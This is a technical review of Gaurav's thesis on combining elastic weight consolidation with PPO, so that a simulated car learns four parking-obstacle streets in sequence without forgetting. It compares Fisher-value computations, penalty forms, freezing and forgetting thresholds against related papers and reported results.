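Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) also tested EWC on Atari games. Their agent was a Double DQN, which estimates the future return of each action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. It has no separate policy network. In each experiment, the agent played ten games from a pool of 19 in random order and returned to the same games several times. A separate model identified the current game. The agent kept a store of recent experience for each game it recognised, and each layer had a few parameters specific to each game. EWC, with lambda set to 400, began to protect what the agent had learned about a game after it had played that game for 20 million frames.

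Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10 across ten games. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. An agent trained with EWC learned several games but did not match ten networks that each trained on a single game. Giving the agent the correct label for each game helped only modestly.

They also checked the Fisher values by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than equal noise on every weight, which supports the diagonal Fisher as a measure of importance. But noise confined to weights with no estimated importance, which should have been harmless, did as much damage as the noise that mostly spared high-Fisher weights, so some of the weights that EWC left free did matter.

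Recurring games are an easier test than a curriculum in which the agent never revisits a task. Each time an old game recurs, the agent gets new data from it, so ordinary training can repair what the penalty failed to protect. Gaurav argues that this interleaving comes close to joint training, in which the agent learns all tasks at once. The timing of the Atari result is consistent with this, since the scores with and without EWC began to diverge only when protected games recurred. Recurrence cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent without EWC revisited the games on the same schedule and still forgot. But in a driving curriculum that never revisits earlier streets, the policy has no chance to relearn the first street, and any damage the penalty fails to prevent lasts for the rest of training.

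Gaurav also found that Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain what they used as the likelihood when computing Fisher values, which they did at each change of game, from 100 stored experiences according to Gaurav. A network that outputs action values does not define action probabilities, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose how to convert one into the other. A PPO policy outputs the probabilities directly. Gaurav switched to PPO partly because the Atari version had no reference implementation, and partly because a DQN converged orders of magnitude more slowly in preliminary runs.

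### PPO-EWC step by step

PPO as Gaurav uses it trains two networks. The policy, also called the actor, chooses actions. The critic estimates the return the car can expect from each state, and the algorithm uses those estimates to compute advantages. Gaurav's PPO-EWC then works as follows:

1. Before the first street, set the penalty to zero.
2. At the start of each street, reinitialise the critic and open an empty set for successful trajectories. The policy keeps its weights.
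3. Run the current policy in several copies of the street in parallel. Compute the advantages, and add any successful trajectories to the set.
4. Update the policy for several epochs on the new data, with the penalty included. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training on this street ends.
5. Compute the Fisher value of every policy weight on the states in the set.
6. Store a copy of the policy's weights.
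7. Add a term to the penalty that uses the new Fisher values and the stored weights, then move to the next street.

On the first street the penalty is zero, so the algorithm is plain PPO. On street $i$, the policy should minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = -L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} \sum_j F_{k,j}\,\big(\theta_j - \theta^*_{k,j}\big)^2,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is PPO's clipped objective, $F_{k,j}$ is the Fisher value of weight $j$ on street $k$, and $\theta^*_{k,j}$ is that weight's stored value. The minus sign matters. PPO maximises $L(\theta)$, but the penalty has to be small. Gaurav's pseudocode says to "optimize" the sum of the two with a plus sign between them. Maximising that sum would reward the network for moving away from the old weights, and minimising it would make driving worse. This is probably a slip in the notation, because the thesis consistently describes the penalty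 as a pull towards the old weights. Coursey and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on damaged robots, print the signs correctly: they negate the clipped objective, add the penalty and minimise the total. They also put $\lambda/2$ in front of the squares where Gaurav's algorithm has $\lambda$, so the same value of lambda pulls twice as hard in Gaurav's version.

The pull on a weight is the derivative of its penalty, $2\lambda F_{k,j}(\theta_j - \theta^*_{k,j})$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, there is one earlier street, and PPO keeps pushing two weights with a constant gradient of 0.1. A weight with a Fisher value of 0.25 stops 0.2 away from its old value, where the pull balances PPO's gradient. A weight with a Fisher value of 0.0099 stops about 5 away. Unlike the reference point of PPO's clip, these old values stay fixed from one round of data to the next.

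When training on the second street begins, the weights equal their stored values, so the penalty is zero and does not oppose the first updates. The critic is also new and its estimates are poor, which can make the advantages noisy. The policy may therefore drift away from good weights before the penalty grows large enough to hold it back. Gaurav's basic algorithm applies the penalty in every epoch, and a variant with a delta setting applies it less often.

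The states in step 5 determine which behaviour the Fisher values describe. Gaurav's set gathers successful trajectories during training on a street, so it can include states that only an early, less skilled policy visited, and it excludes every failed drive. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) used the last 20 episodes on each task, and the 2026 paper by Coursey and colleagues used the final episode. Those samples reflect what the trained policy does, including its mistakes, but a single episode may contain very few of the situations that matter, such as a close approach to a parked car.

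### Why protect only the policy

Only the policy controls the car during driving. Gaurav keeps the policy and the critic in separate networks and concludes that it is enough to preserve the policy, without the critic's value estimates. This argument is sound for a car that drives an old street without further training. Both papers by Coursey and colleagues also apply the penalty only to the policy.

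The policy and the critic need separate networks so that the critic can change freely while the policy is protected. Earlier continual-learning systems often shared some layers between the policy and the value estimate. If a shared layer changed to suit the critic on a new street, the policy's behaviour would change too. The Atari agent had no separate policy. It chose actions using its action values, so protecting those values also protected its behaviour.

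If the car later resumes training on an old street, the reinitialised critic has to learn that street's returns again, even though the policy may still drive well there. The critic's early errors then affect the policy's updates.

### Discrete and continuous actions

Steering and acceleration are continuous, and PPO usually handles them with a Gaussian policy. The network outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent samples its action from that distribution during training. Gaurav instead gave the car a fixed list of discrete commands, arguing that a Gaussian policy "cannot be used to compute the Fisher Matrix". In the thesis, Gaurav reasons that the Fisher matrix needs a likelihood and its gradient, and that a Gaussian policy is a generative model.

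That reasoning is mistaken. A Gaussian policy has a probability density, and the density has a usable gradient. For one continuous action $a$ with a fixed $\sigma$,

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = -\frac{\big(a - \mu_\theta(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{a - \mu_\theta(s)}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

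The average of $(a-\mu_\theta(s))^2$ over the policy's own actions is $\sigma^2$, so the Fisher value is

$$F_j(s) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2.$$

If the network also learns $\sigma$, the formula gains a second term, $\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\big(\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial \theta_j}\big)^2$. PPO uses the same density when it trains a Gaussian policy, because its probability ratio compares an action's density before and after an update. Coursey and colleagues later applied PPO with EWC to simulated robots with six and eight continuous joint torques, and estimated the Fisher values from squared gradients of the log-policy.

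Fisher values shrink towards zero as a discrete policy becomes certain of an action, but they grow as a Gaussian policy becomes more certain, because it does so by lowering $\sigma$. If changing a weight moves the mean steering command by the same amount, that weight's Fisher value is 4 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100 at $\sigma = 0.1$. The values also depend on the units of the action, so a lambda that works for discrete commands is little help in choosing one for continuous steering.

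Discrete actions have a different advantage, which the thesis does not mention. With a short list of commands, the algorithm can calculate the Fisher value in each state by summing over all of them instead of sampling actions. In the two-action example at $p = 0.99$, the squared gradient is 0.0001 when the policy brakes and 0.98 when it drives on. Most of the true value, 0.0099, comes from the rare action. There is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 actions doesn't include the rare one, and the estimate is then about a hundred times too small.

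### How to compute the Fisher values

Published implementations of EWC compute the Fisher values in several ways, and the choice is rarely reported. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them on image classification, where the class label corresponds to the action in PPO. The harder of the two tests, Split CIFAR-10, divides ten classes of photographs into five tasks of two classes each. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one, over 30 runs, with the best lambda for each version.

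| Version | What it squares and averages | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the gradient for every class, weighted by the network's probability | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images | the same, on a random subset | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled | the gradient for one class drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | the gradient for the correct class only | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
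| Batched | the combined gradient of 128 images | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No EWC | – | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

Any version of EWC was far better than none. The exact version beat the empirical version by 1.6 points, but the standard error on each figure is about 0.7, so its advantage is less certain than van de Ven suggests. On an easier test with handwritten digits, all the versions reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a lambda orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Batching combines gradients before squaring them, so opposite gradients cancel. For example, two images with gradients of +1 and −1 have an average square of 1, but the square of their sum is 0. Van de Ven therefore advises researchers to describe their computation, to avoid copying lambda from another paper, and to save time by using the exact formula on fewer data points.

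For a driving policy, the exact version would sum over the available commands at each stored state. The formula in the papers by Coursey and colleagues instead uses the action the policy took. If the samples come from the final policy, this amounts to the sampled version, because the policy drew the action from its own probabilities. The formula resembles the empirical version, but reinforcement learning has no correct label to use in place of the action.

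EWC could avoid the separate Fisher computation by reusing the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers such as Adam already keep for each weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested this and reports slightly better results than with the Fisher values in all three of its continual-learning set-ups. Both methods did much better than giving every weight equal importance. The tests gave the network the identity of each task and included image classification on CIFAR-100. Under PPO, the running average would reflect more than the policy's sensitivity to each weight, because the gradients also contain the advantages and the EWC penalty. A weight could look unimportant simply because the advantages were small late in training.

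Two papers address EWC's tendency to assign low importance to the weights behind confident predictions. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) observe that a well-trained classifier is usually confident and correct by the time EWC measures importance, so the gradients are close to zero. They reverse the sign of the network's output scores during the importance calculation, which makes a confident correct answer produce a large gradient. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) divides each example's contribution by the sum of a small damping constant and the squared size of the example's gradient at the network's output. The resulting importance reflects how strongly each weight affects the output, whether or not the network already fits the example well.

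Applied to the score $z$ of the two-action policy, when the car takes the action with probability $p$, the formulas give very different importance:

| Calculation | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Empirical, $(1-p)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Reversed scores, $p^2$ | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Wiest's normalisation, no damping | 1 | 1 |

Liu and Chang found large improvements over ordinary EWC in image classification and in instruction tuning of models that handle images and text. Wiest tested classification, segmentation, language, forecasting and diffusion models, and found that versions of the normalised penalty matched or beat EWC and outperformed the reversed scores. In a held-out image test, removing only the gradient weighting raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

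Neither paper tests reinforcement learning, and their methods may not carry over to it unchanged. In classification, training labels identify the right answers, so the formulas can give extra importance to confident correct answers. A driving policy can be just as confident in a bad action, and the same formulas would then protect the mistake. Using only successful trajectories, as Gaurav does, would filter out some of these cases, but a successful drive can still contain a needless swerve.

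### One penalty per street or one in total

Step 7 of PPO-EWC adds a new penalty after each street, so a car training on its fourth street has three penalties, one for each earlier street. Coursey and colleagues do the same with their robots. The 2025 paper's abstract calls its method "online" EWC, but that name usually refers to a version with a single running penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues said that a third task could use two separate penalties, or one, since the sum of two quadratics is itself a quadratic. Huszár objected that the separate penalties do not follow from the Bayesian argument once there are more than two tasks, because they count the early data twice. A network with one weight makes the objection concrete. Let the losses on streets A and B be

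$$\ell_A(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad \ell_B(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 4)^2,$$

so A is best at 0 and B at 4. EWC trains on B with a spring to 0 and settles at $\theta^*_B = 2$, which is also the best compromise between the two streets. When street C arrives, the multi-task version attaches one spring to 0 and another to 2. Together they pull the weight towards 1. But the value 2 already reflects the pull of street A, so A now counts twice and B gets less than its share.

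Huszár's version keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the Fisher values from all earlier tasks:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \Big(\sum_{k<i} \lambda_k F_{k,j}\Big)\big(\theta_j - \theta^*_{i-1,j}\big)^2 .$$

In the example, this is a spring of double stiffness attached to 2, which matches the sum of the two original losses exactly. Storage also stays constant however many streets there are, because the algorithm needs only the latest weights and a running total of Fisher values. Huszár adds that separate penalties can still be used if their centres are corrected. In the example, the corrected centre for B is 4, its own optimum.

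The original team replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018, defending their penalty as empirically valid. But Huszár had asked whether the penalty follows from the derivation, and a penalty can work well in experiments even if it doesn't. He allowed that a search over lambda could compensate for the bias, in which case experiments might never reveal it. Extra weight on early tasks is also not obviously bad for a car that learned to avoid collisions on its first streets. But the developer has not chosen the amount of extra weight, which depends on the order of the streets.

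*Progress & Compress* (2018) adopted a single running penalty very similar to Huszár's and reported that it can perform well in practice. This is the version usually called online EWC. It also includes a deliberate forgetting mechanism, a decay factor $\beta$ that shrinks the old importance values whenever a task ends:

$$\bar F_j \leftarrow \beta\,\bar F_j + F_{i,j}.$$

Decay keeps the summed Fisher values from growing until the network can no longer learn. With $\beta = 0.9$, however, the first street's Fisher values shrink to 35% of their original size after ten more streets, even if the rule against hitting parked cars is just as strict. Setting $\beta$ to 1 removes the decay and gives Huszár's penalty with equal coefficients for all streets. The penalty for changing the network's weights then grows with each street, which makes the next street harder to learn.

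## How strongly to hold the old weights

Lambda sets how much of the old driving a network keeps and how much of the new street it can learn. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, proved this trade-off for two linear regression tasks. With a larger penalty, the model forgets less of the first task but learns less from the second. Gaurav also looked at the shape of the pull, meaning how its force changes as a weight moves away from its old value.

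A stability bias is any term or rule in training that pulls the network towards its earlier weights or outputs. The name comes from the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. A flexible model can fit many functions, so its fit varies a lot between samples of data. This variation is called variance. Restricting the model reduces variance but adds a systematic error, called bias, if the right answer lies outside the restriction. Gaurav uses "variance" more loosely, for the range of solutions a network can reach. Training on a new street can take the weights anywhere if there is no pull, while a strong pull leaves only solutions close to the old weights, and perhaps none of those can steer past three parked cars.

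Gaurav therefore planned to weaken the bias toward the old weights in order to retain more. Taken literally, this cannot work, because removing the bias altogether gives ordinary training, which forgets the most. Some of the proposed methods did score better than EWC, so something other than a weaker bias must explain their scores.

### Two parts of a training step

With learning rate $\eta$ and a penalty $G$, one step of gradient descent is

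$$\theta \leftarrow \theta \;-\; \underbrace{\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)}_{\text{plasticity update}} \;-\; \underbrace{\eta\lambda\,\nabla G(\theta)}_{\text{stability update}} .$$

The plasticity update improves performance on the current task, and the stability update moves the network back towards its earlier behaviour. In classification, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1/P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so the plasticity update can be very large for an example the network gets badly wrong. In driving, the plasticity update comes from PPO's clipped objective.

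For classification, Gaurav writes EWC with $\lambda/2$ in front of the squares, which makes the pull on weight $j$ equal to $\lambda F_j(\theta_j-\theta^*_j)$. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, rearranged the step:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda F_j)\,\theta_j + \eta\lambda F_j\,\theta^*_j - \eta\,g_j ,$$

where $g_j$ is the new task's gradient. Each step therefore averages the current weight with its old value before adding what the new task asks for. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 100$ and $F_j = 0.5$, the weight moves 5% of the way back at every step. Over many steps, this has the effect of a lower learning rate for important weights.

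The rearranged form also shows why lambda has an upper limit. If $\eta\lambda F_j$ exceeds 1, the step overshoots the old value. Above 2, each step would land farther from the old value than the last, even without a new task. Lubana and colleagues trained a six-layer image classifier with 1.2 million weights and found that EWC became unstable when the product exceeded 1 for just five weights. Capping the importance values so that the product stayed at or below 1 restored stable training and good accuracy. A run that fails at high lambda may therefore have a numerical problem, not just old weights held too strongly.

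The best lambda also depends on the number of tasks. In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) proved that in their setting the best fixed lambda grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks $T$, as $T/\ln T$. With a smaller lambda, the error soon stopped improving, and with a much larger one the model barely learned. Small neural networks trained on handwritten digits followed the same pattern. They advise tuning lambda on ten tasks and multiplying it by 100 for a thousand.

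A developer using PPO-EWC should not copy that advice directly. The study uses one penalty, centred on the latest weights, whereas PPO-EWC adds a penalty after every street, so its total pull already grows with the number of streets. The study's tasks are also random variations on a shared rule, not a progression from easy to hard. Finally, the study simplifies the penalty by pulling every weight equally, and cites experiments in which this worked about as well as Fisher weighting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that Fisher weighting worked better on scrambled digits, so it is still unclear how much the individual importance values help.

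### A spring or a constant pull

Gaurav's main alternative to the spring replaces the square with an absolute value:

$$G(\theta) = \sum_j C_j\,\big|\theta_j - \theta^*_j\big| .$$

Here $C_j$ is a different measure of importance, derived below. The pull on a displaced weight is $\lambda C_j$ however far the weight has moved, which is why Gaurav calls this a weaker bias than EWC's.

The two pulls are equal when $\lambda F_j|\theta_j-\theta^*_j| = \lambda C_j$, which happens at a displacement of $C_j/F_j$. With $C = 0.1$ and $F = 0.5$, that is 0.2. For $\lambda = 1$:

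| Distance from the old weight | Squared penalty's pull | Absolute-value penalty's pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The absolute-value penalty is weaker than EWC beyond 0.2 and stronger within it. At 0.02 it pulls ten times as hard. (The squared pull is twice as strong in Gaurav's driving algorithm, which would put the crossing point at 0.1.)

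The penalties differ close to the old weight, and this difference determines which weights move at all. Suppose the new task pushes a weight with a constant gradient of 0.05. Under the squared penalty, the weight settles 0.1 away from its old value, where the forces balance. Under the absolute-value penalty, it stays where it is because the push is weaker than the penalty's constant pull of 0.1. If the new task pushes with 0.3 instead, the squared penalty stops the weight 0.6 away, but the absolute-value penalty cannot stop it until the new task's gradient falls to 0.1. The absolute-value penalty therefore tends to leave many weights in place and let a few move far. In practice, ordinary gradient steps make a held weight hover around its old value, because the pull changes direction whenever the weight crosses it.

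The same contrast exists in regression, where LASSO penalises absolute values and sets many coefficients to exactly zero, while ridge regression penalises squares and shrinks them all. Gaurav also draws this comparison, and it explains the better retention more convincingly than the word "weaker" does. In a two-task test, the absolute-value version best balanced the old and new tasks at a lower lambda than a squared version did, as a stronger pull near the old weights would produce. This does not prove the explanation, because the two versions also computed importance differently.

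Whether the absolute-value or the squared penalty works better depends on how many weights the new task needs to change. Karpel, Evron and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime*, compared the two on synthetic data and handwritten digits, over five seeds. When only a few inputs or neurons determined the labels, the absolute-value penalty often did better. When more of them mattered, it stopped improving early and the squared penalty overtook it. All the tasks shared one underlying rule, so the experiments did not test what happens when a new task conflicts with an old one. For driving, the results suggest that the absolute-value penalty would suit a street that needs large changes to a few weights, but would hinder learning on a street that needs small changes to most of them.

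### The bound behind the absolute-value penalty

EWC starts from the divergence between old and new probabilities. Gaurav wanted to limit the change in the probabilities themselves. Let $P^m(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to label $m$ for input $x$, and let $\Delta_j = \theta_j-\theta^*_j$. For small changes, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\big|P^m_{\text{new}}(x) - P^m_{\text{old}}(x)\big| \;\approx\; \Big|\sum_j \Delta_j\,\frac{\partial P^m(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\Big| \;\le\; \sum_j |\Delta_j|\,\Big|\frac{\partial P^m(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\Big| .$$

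The inequality holds because contributions with opposite signs can only cancel. Averaging over the old data gives

$$\text{average change in } P^m \;\lesssim\; \sum_j C^m_j\,|\Delta_j|, \qquad C^m_j = \text{average of } \Big|\frac{\partial P^m(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\Big| ,$$

with all derivatives taken at the old weights. If $C = 0.1$ and only that weight moves, by 0.2, the probability changes by at most about 0.02 on average.

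The bound limits the average change, so it doesn't protect any particular decision. An average change of 0.01 over a thousand images could mean that every probability shifted slightly, or that ten images went from certainly right to certainly wrong, although the first-order approximation would be less reliable for changes that large.

Gaurav also gives a squared version and says that it follows similarly, but it is not a true bound because it leaves out the interaction between the weights, as EWC's diagonal does. If two weights each have a derivative of 1 and each rise by 0.1, the output changes by about 0.2, so the squared change is about 0.04, but the formula gives only $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

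The definition of $C$ shows how far the "weaker" claim can fail. If we treat the two-action score from the discussion of EWC as a two-label classifier, the derivative of the probability with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. Gaurav's classification version of EWC uses the empirical Fisher value, which is $(1-p)^2 = 0.0001$ for a correct prediction. The two penalties would then pull equally only at a displacement of 99. For a weight that serves only confident, correct predictions, the absolute-value penalty is therefore stronger at any distance the weight is likely to move.

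### Freezing, thresholds and the choice of outputs

Even a strong penalty lets important weights drift slightly, and small drifts can add up over many tasks. Gaurav's "Fisher freezing" ranks the weights by Fisher value after the first task and stops updating the top $p$ per cent, while EWC penalises changes to the rest. On two tasks with $\lambda = 1$, freezing more weights raised accuracy on the first task and lowered it on the second.

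Freezing keeps the chosen weights fixed, but the network's outputs can still change as training changes the other weights. It might also protect the wrong layers. According to Lubana and colleagues, the common importance measures give lower values to deeper layers, where most forgetting happens. If so, ranking all the weights together would freeze mainly the early layers, and much of the forgetting could still happen.

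A forgetting threshold puts the limit on estimated forgetting instead of on individual weights. The objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[g_k(\theta) \le c_k \text{ for every earlier task } k\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_k g_k(\theta),$$

where $g_k$ is the estimated change in outputs on task $k$ and the bracket equals 1 if every limit holds and 0 otherwise. When any $g_k$ exceeds its limit, learning on the new task stops and only the penalty acts until the estimate is back within bounds. The network can still cross the limit briefly, since the switch reacts only after a step has gone too far. Gaurav also lets the limits grow as tasks accumulate. Starting at 0.05 and adding 0.025 for each further task, three more tasks would raise the permitted change to 0.125. That is generous for behaviour that has passed a safety check, though a developer could set the increase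 to zero.

A developer also has to decide which outputs the penalty should preserve. Gaurav describes four cases. In the table, a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, but the second label is correct, so the network is confidently wrong.

| Case | What it preserves | Weight on each output |
|---|---|---|
| I | every output equally | 1, 1, 1 |
| II | every output, in proportion to its probability | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
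| III | the correct label's output | 0, 1, 0 |
| IV | the correct label's output, in proportion to its probability | 0, 0.08, 0 |

Case II is meant for safety-calibrated systems, in which engineers have tuned other components to the network's existing outputs, including its mistakes. Case II would mostly preserve the wrong answer here, while Case IV would leave the network almost free to correct it. A driving policy has no correct label for each state, so only Cases I and II apply directly.

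Case II protects confident decisions less than its description suggests. It multiplies each derivative by the output's probability, but the derivative itself shrinks as the network becomes certain. For the two-label classifier, the weights $p$ and $1-p$ add up to 1, and the total importance is again $p(1-p)$, so Case II gives confident decisions as little importance as EWC's exact Fisher values do. When a network has only two outputs, they change by equal and opposite amounts, so Cases II and III give the same penalty and Case I gives exactly twice as much. Adjusting lambda removes this difference.

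For driving, Gaurav kept EWC's squared penalty but applied it less often, because the stability update changes the policy in ways that can interfere with PPO's trial and error. The method applies the penalty once every $\delta$ training epochs, so at $\delta = 1$ the penalty acts in every epoch, and at a very high value the method becomes plain PPO. With small steps, $\delta = 8$ is roughly the same as dividing lambda by eight, so the weight that stopped 0.2 away from its old value in the earlier PPO-EWC example would stop about 1.6 away. Unlike a smaller lambda, $\delta = 8$ also lets the policy learn for seven epochs without the penalty between applications.

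### The image-classification tests

Gaurav tested the penalties, freezing and thresholds on five sequences of image tasks. Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits differently in each task, and Split MNIST uses a different pair of digits in each task. Similar EMNIST uses sets of look-alike characters, such as 2/O/U followed by Z/8/V. The two CIFAR-100 sequences use photographs, and every task in the "similar" one uses the same three broad categories. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and trained for 20 epochs. For photographs, their inputs were features from a larger pretrained network.

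The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, in per cent, with the standard deviation across five seeds.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Similar EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | Similar CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.6 ± 1.0 | 63.4 ± 0.4 | 75.4 ± 1.2 | 37.5 ± 5.7 | 76.2 ± 0.5 |
| EWC | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 70.8 ± 2.7 | 89.6 ± 3.0 | 61.7 ± 2.4 | 83.8 ± 2.1 |
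| EWC with freezing | 94.5 ± 0.3 | 72.0 ± 2.8 | 89.2 ± 3.0 | 65.4 ± 3.4 | 85.0 ± 1.4 |
| Squared output penalty | 94.3 ± 0.3 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 89.5 ± 2.6 | 61.2 ± 2.1 | 83.6 ± 0.6 |
| Absolute-value penalty | 95.0 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 2.0 | 88.6 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 4.9 | 84.3 ± 1.6 |
| Absolute-value penalty with threshold | 95.1 ± 0.1 | 80.0 ± 1.9 | 93.0 ± 0.8 | 65.8 ± 4.8 | 83.9 ± 1.8 |

Every method beat training without a penalty by a wide margin. The absolute-value penalty clearly improved on EWC for Permuted MNIST and Split MNIST, but on the other three sequences the differences were within the spread between seeds. The squared output penalty scored about the same as EWC on all five sequences. Since it uses the new importance values but keeps EWC's squared form, the gain on Split MNIST probably came from the absolute-value form of the penalty.

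Freezing had a higher mean than EWC on four of the five sequences, mostly by small amounts. The best share of weights to freeze was 20% to 40% for handwritten characters and 60% to 80% for photographs, so a developer could not safely reuse a value from one kind of data on another. The threshold helped most on Similar EMNIST, where it added 4.4 points.

The comparison favours methods with more settings to tune. Gaurav chose the settings by validation accuracy on a single seed, then reported validation accuracy again for the final results. For handwritten characters, the search covered five values of lambda for EWC. A full grid for the absolute-value penalty with a threshold has 400 combinations across all four cases, and the table shows only the best case. Part of the threshold's advantage could come from this larger search, which is more likely to find a setting that scores well by chance.

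Different cases gave the best results on different sequences, and at the best lambda all four retained about the same share of old predictions. This may be partly because three of the cases are nearly equivalent for two-label tasks, but Similar EMNIST has three labels and showed no clear order either. The experiments therefore do not support choosing Case II for a safety-calibrated system, even though the reasoning behind it is sensible.

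### Average accuracy and changed decisions

Gaurav wanted to keep decisions that had passed a safety check, but the main results measure average accuracy. The absolute-value penalty's 1.1-point lead over EWC on Permuted MNIST could come from remembering the first task better or from learning the last one better, and the average does not distinguish them. The thesis defines a more suitable measure called retention, which is the percentage of first-task predictions that stay the same after training on the second task. It reports retention only as smoothed curves for a two-task version of Similar EMNIST, and compares the four cases with one another but not with EWC.

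Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. Yan and colleagues use the term "negative flip" for an image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the disagreements split evenly between gains and losses, replacing one model with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of images with no change in accuracy.

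Training can reduce these flips directly. In another test, Yan and colleagues penalised differences from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate barely changed, from 30.29% to 30.47%. The aim resembles that of Case IV, but the penalty acts on outputs and requires images on which to compare the two models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work that requires the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit.

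Retention and negative flips suit different systems. Retention counts every unchanged prediction, right or wrong, so it fits a system whose other components depend on all the network's outputs. For a driving policy, the closest equivalent of a negative flip is a recorded state where the old policy chose a safe action and the new policy chooses an unsafe one. A developer could count these states after each street if the simulator can classify actions as safe or unsafe.

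## The four-stage driving experiment and later driving studies

Gaurav trained a car on four streets in order, using a version of WiseMove, without returning it to an earlier street. The driving test measured how many of the four streets the resulting policy could solve, rather than how many decisions had changed.

### The four streets

Each street has two lanes, and all the other vehicles are parked. The learning car starts at the left end and has to drive past the parked cars without hitting them or leaving the road.

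| Order | Environment | Parked cars | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OneStoppedCarOpposite | one in the opposite lane | reach the far end of the road in its own lane |
| 2 | OneStoppedCar | one in the car's own lane | get 10 metres past it |
| 3 | TwoStoppedCars | two in the car's own lane | get 10 metres past the second |
| 4 | ThreeStoppedCars | two in the car's own lane, then one in the opposite lane | get 10 metres past the third |

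The fourth street is the hardest because the car should change lanes twice.

At each step the policy picks one of 13 commands. Nine apply full acceleration, each with a different steering input from hard left through straight ahead to hard right. The other four leave the steering alone and apply half acceleration, no acceleration, half braking or full braking. The policy therefore can't turn the wheel and brake in the same step.

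The network receives 13 inputs. Seven describe the car: two position coordinates, speed, acceleration, heading and two steering values. The other six are propositions, such as *stopped*, *out of bounds* and *collided*.

The rewards are simple:

- −1 for every time step;
- −100 for a collision, for leaving the road or for stopping;
- +250 for reaching the goal, which is 100 plus the time limit of 150 steps.

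Penalizing stops keeps the car from learning to wait forever, but it also gives a safe stop behind a parked car the same penalty as hitting it.

### Training and results

Gaurav trained for 200,000 time steps on each street. A run that failed to learn a street did not continue to the later ones. During evaluation, the car always took its most probable command.

Plain PPO solved an average of 1.4 of the four streets over ten random seeds. It solved all four with one seed, which Gaurav describes as accidental. If the average includes that seed, PPO solved an average of about 1.1 streets with the other nine.

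PPO-EWC solved all four streets in more seeds than plain PPO, but not in every seed. This comparison used $\delta = 8$, which applies the penalty in every eighth training epoch. The thesis does not report how many seeds succeeded and shows the average number of streets solved only in a plot.

That plot covers 20 seeds, a range of $\lambda$ values and four values of $\delta$ (1, 2, 4 and 8). The best $\lambda$ was near 1. Above it, the number of streets solved fell as $\lambda$ rose, some runs could not get beyond two streets, and $\delta = 8$ did better than $\delta = 1$. Below it, there was no clear trend.

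Gaurav also tried joint training, in which the car switches evenly between streets throughout. Its performance is normally the target for sequential methods. Here it did not solve all the streets satisfactorily, even with the same total number of steps (400,000 for two streets, 600,000 for three and 800,000 for four). Gaurav expected longer training to fix this but did not test it.

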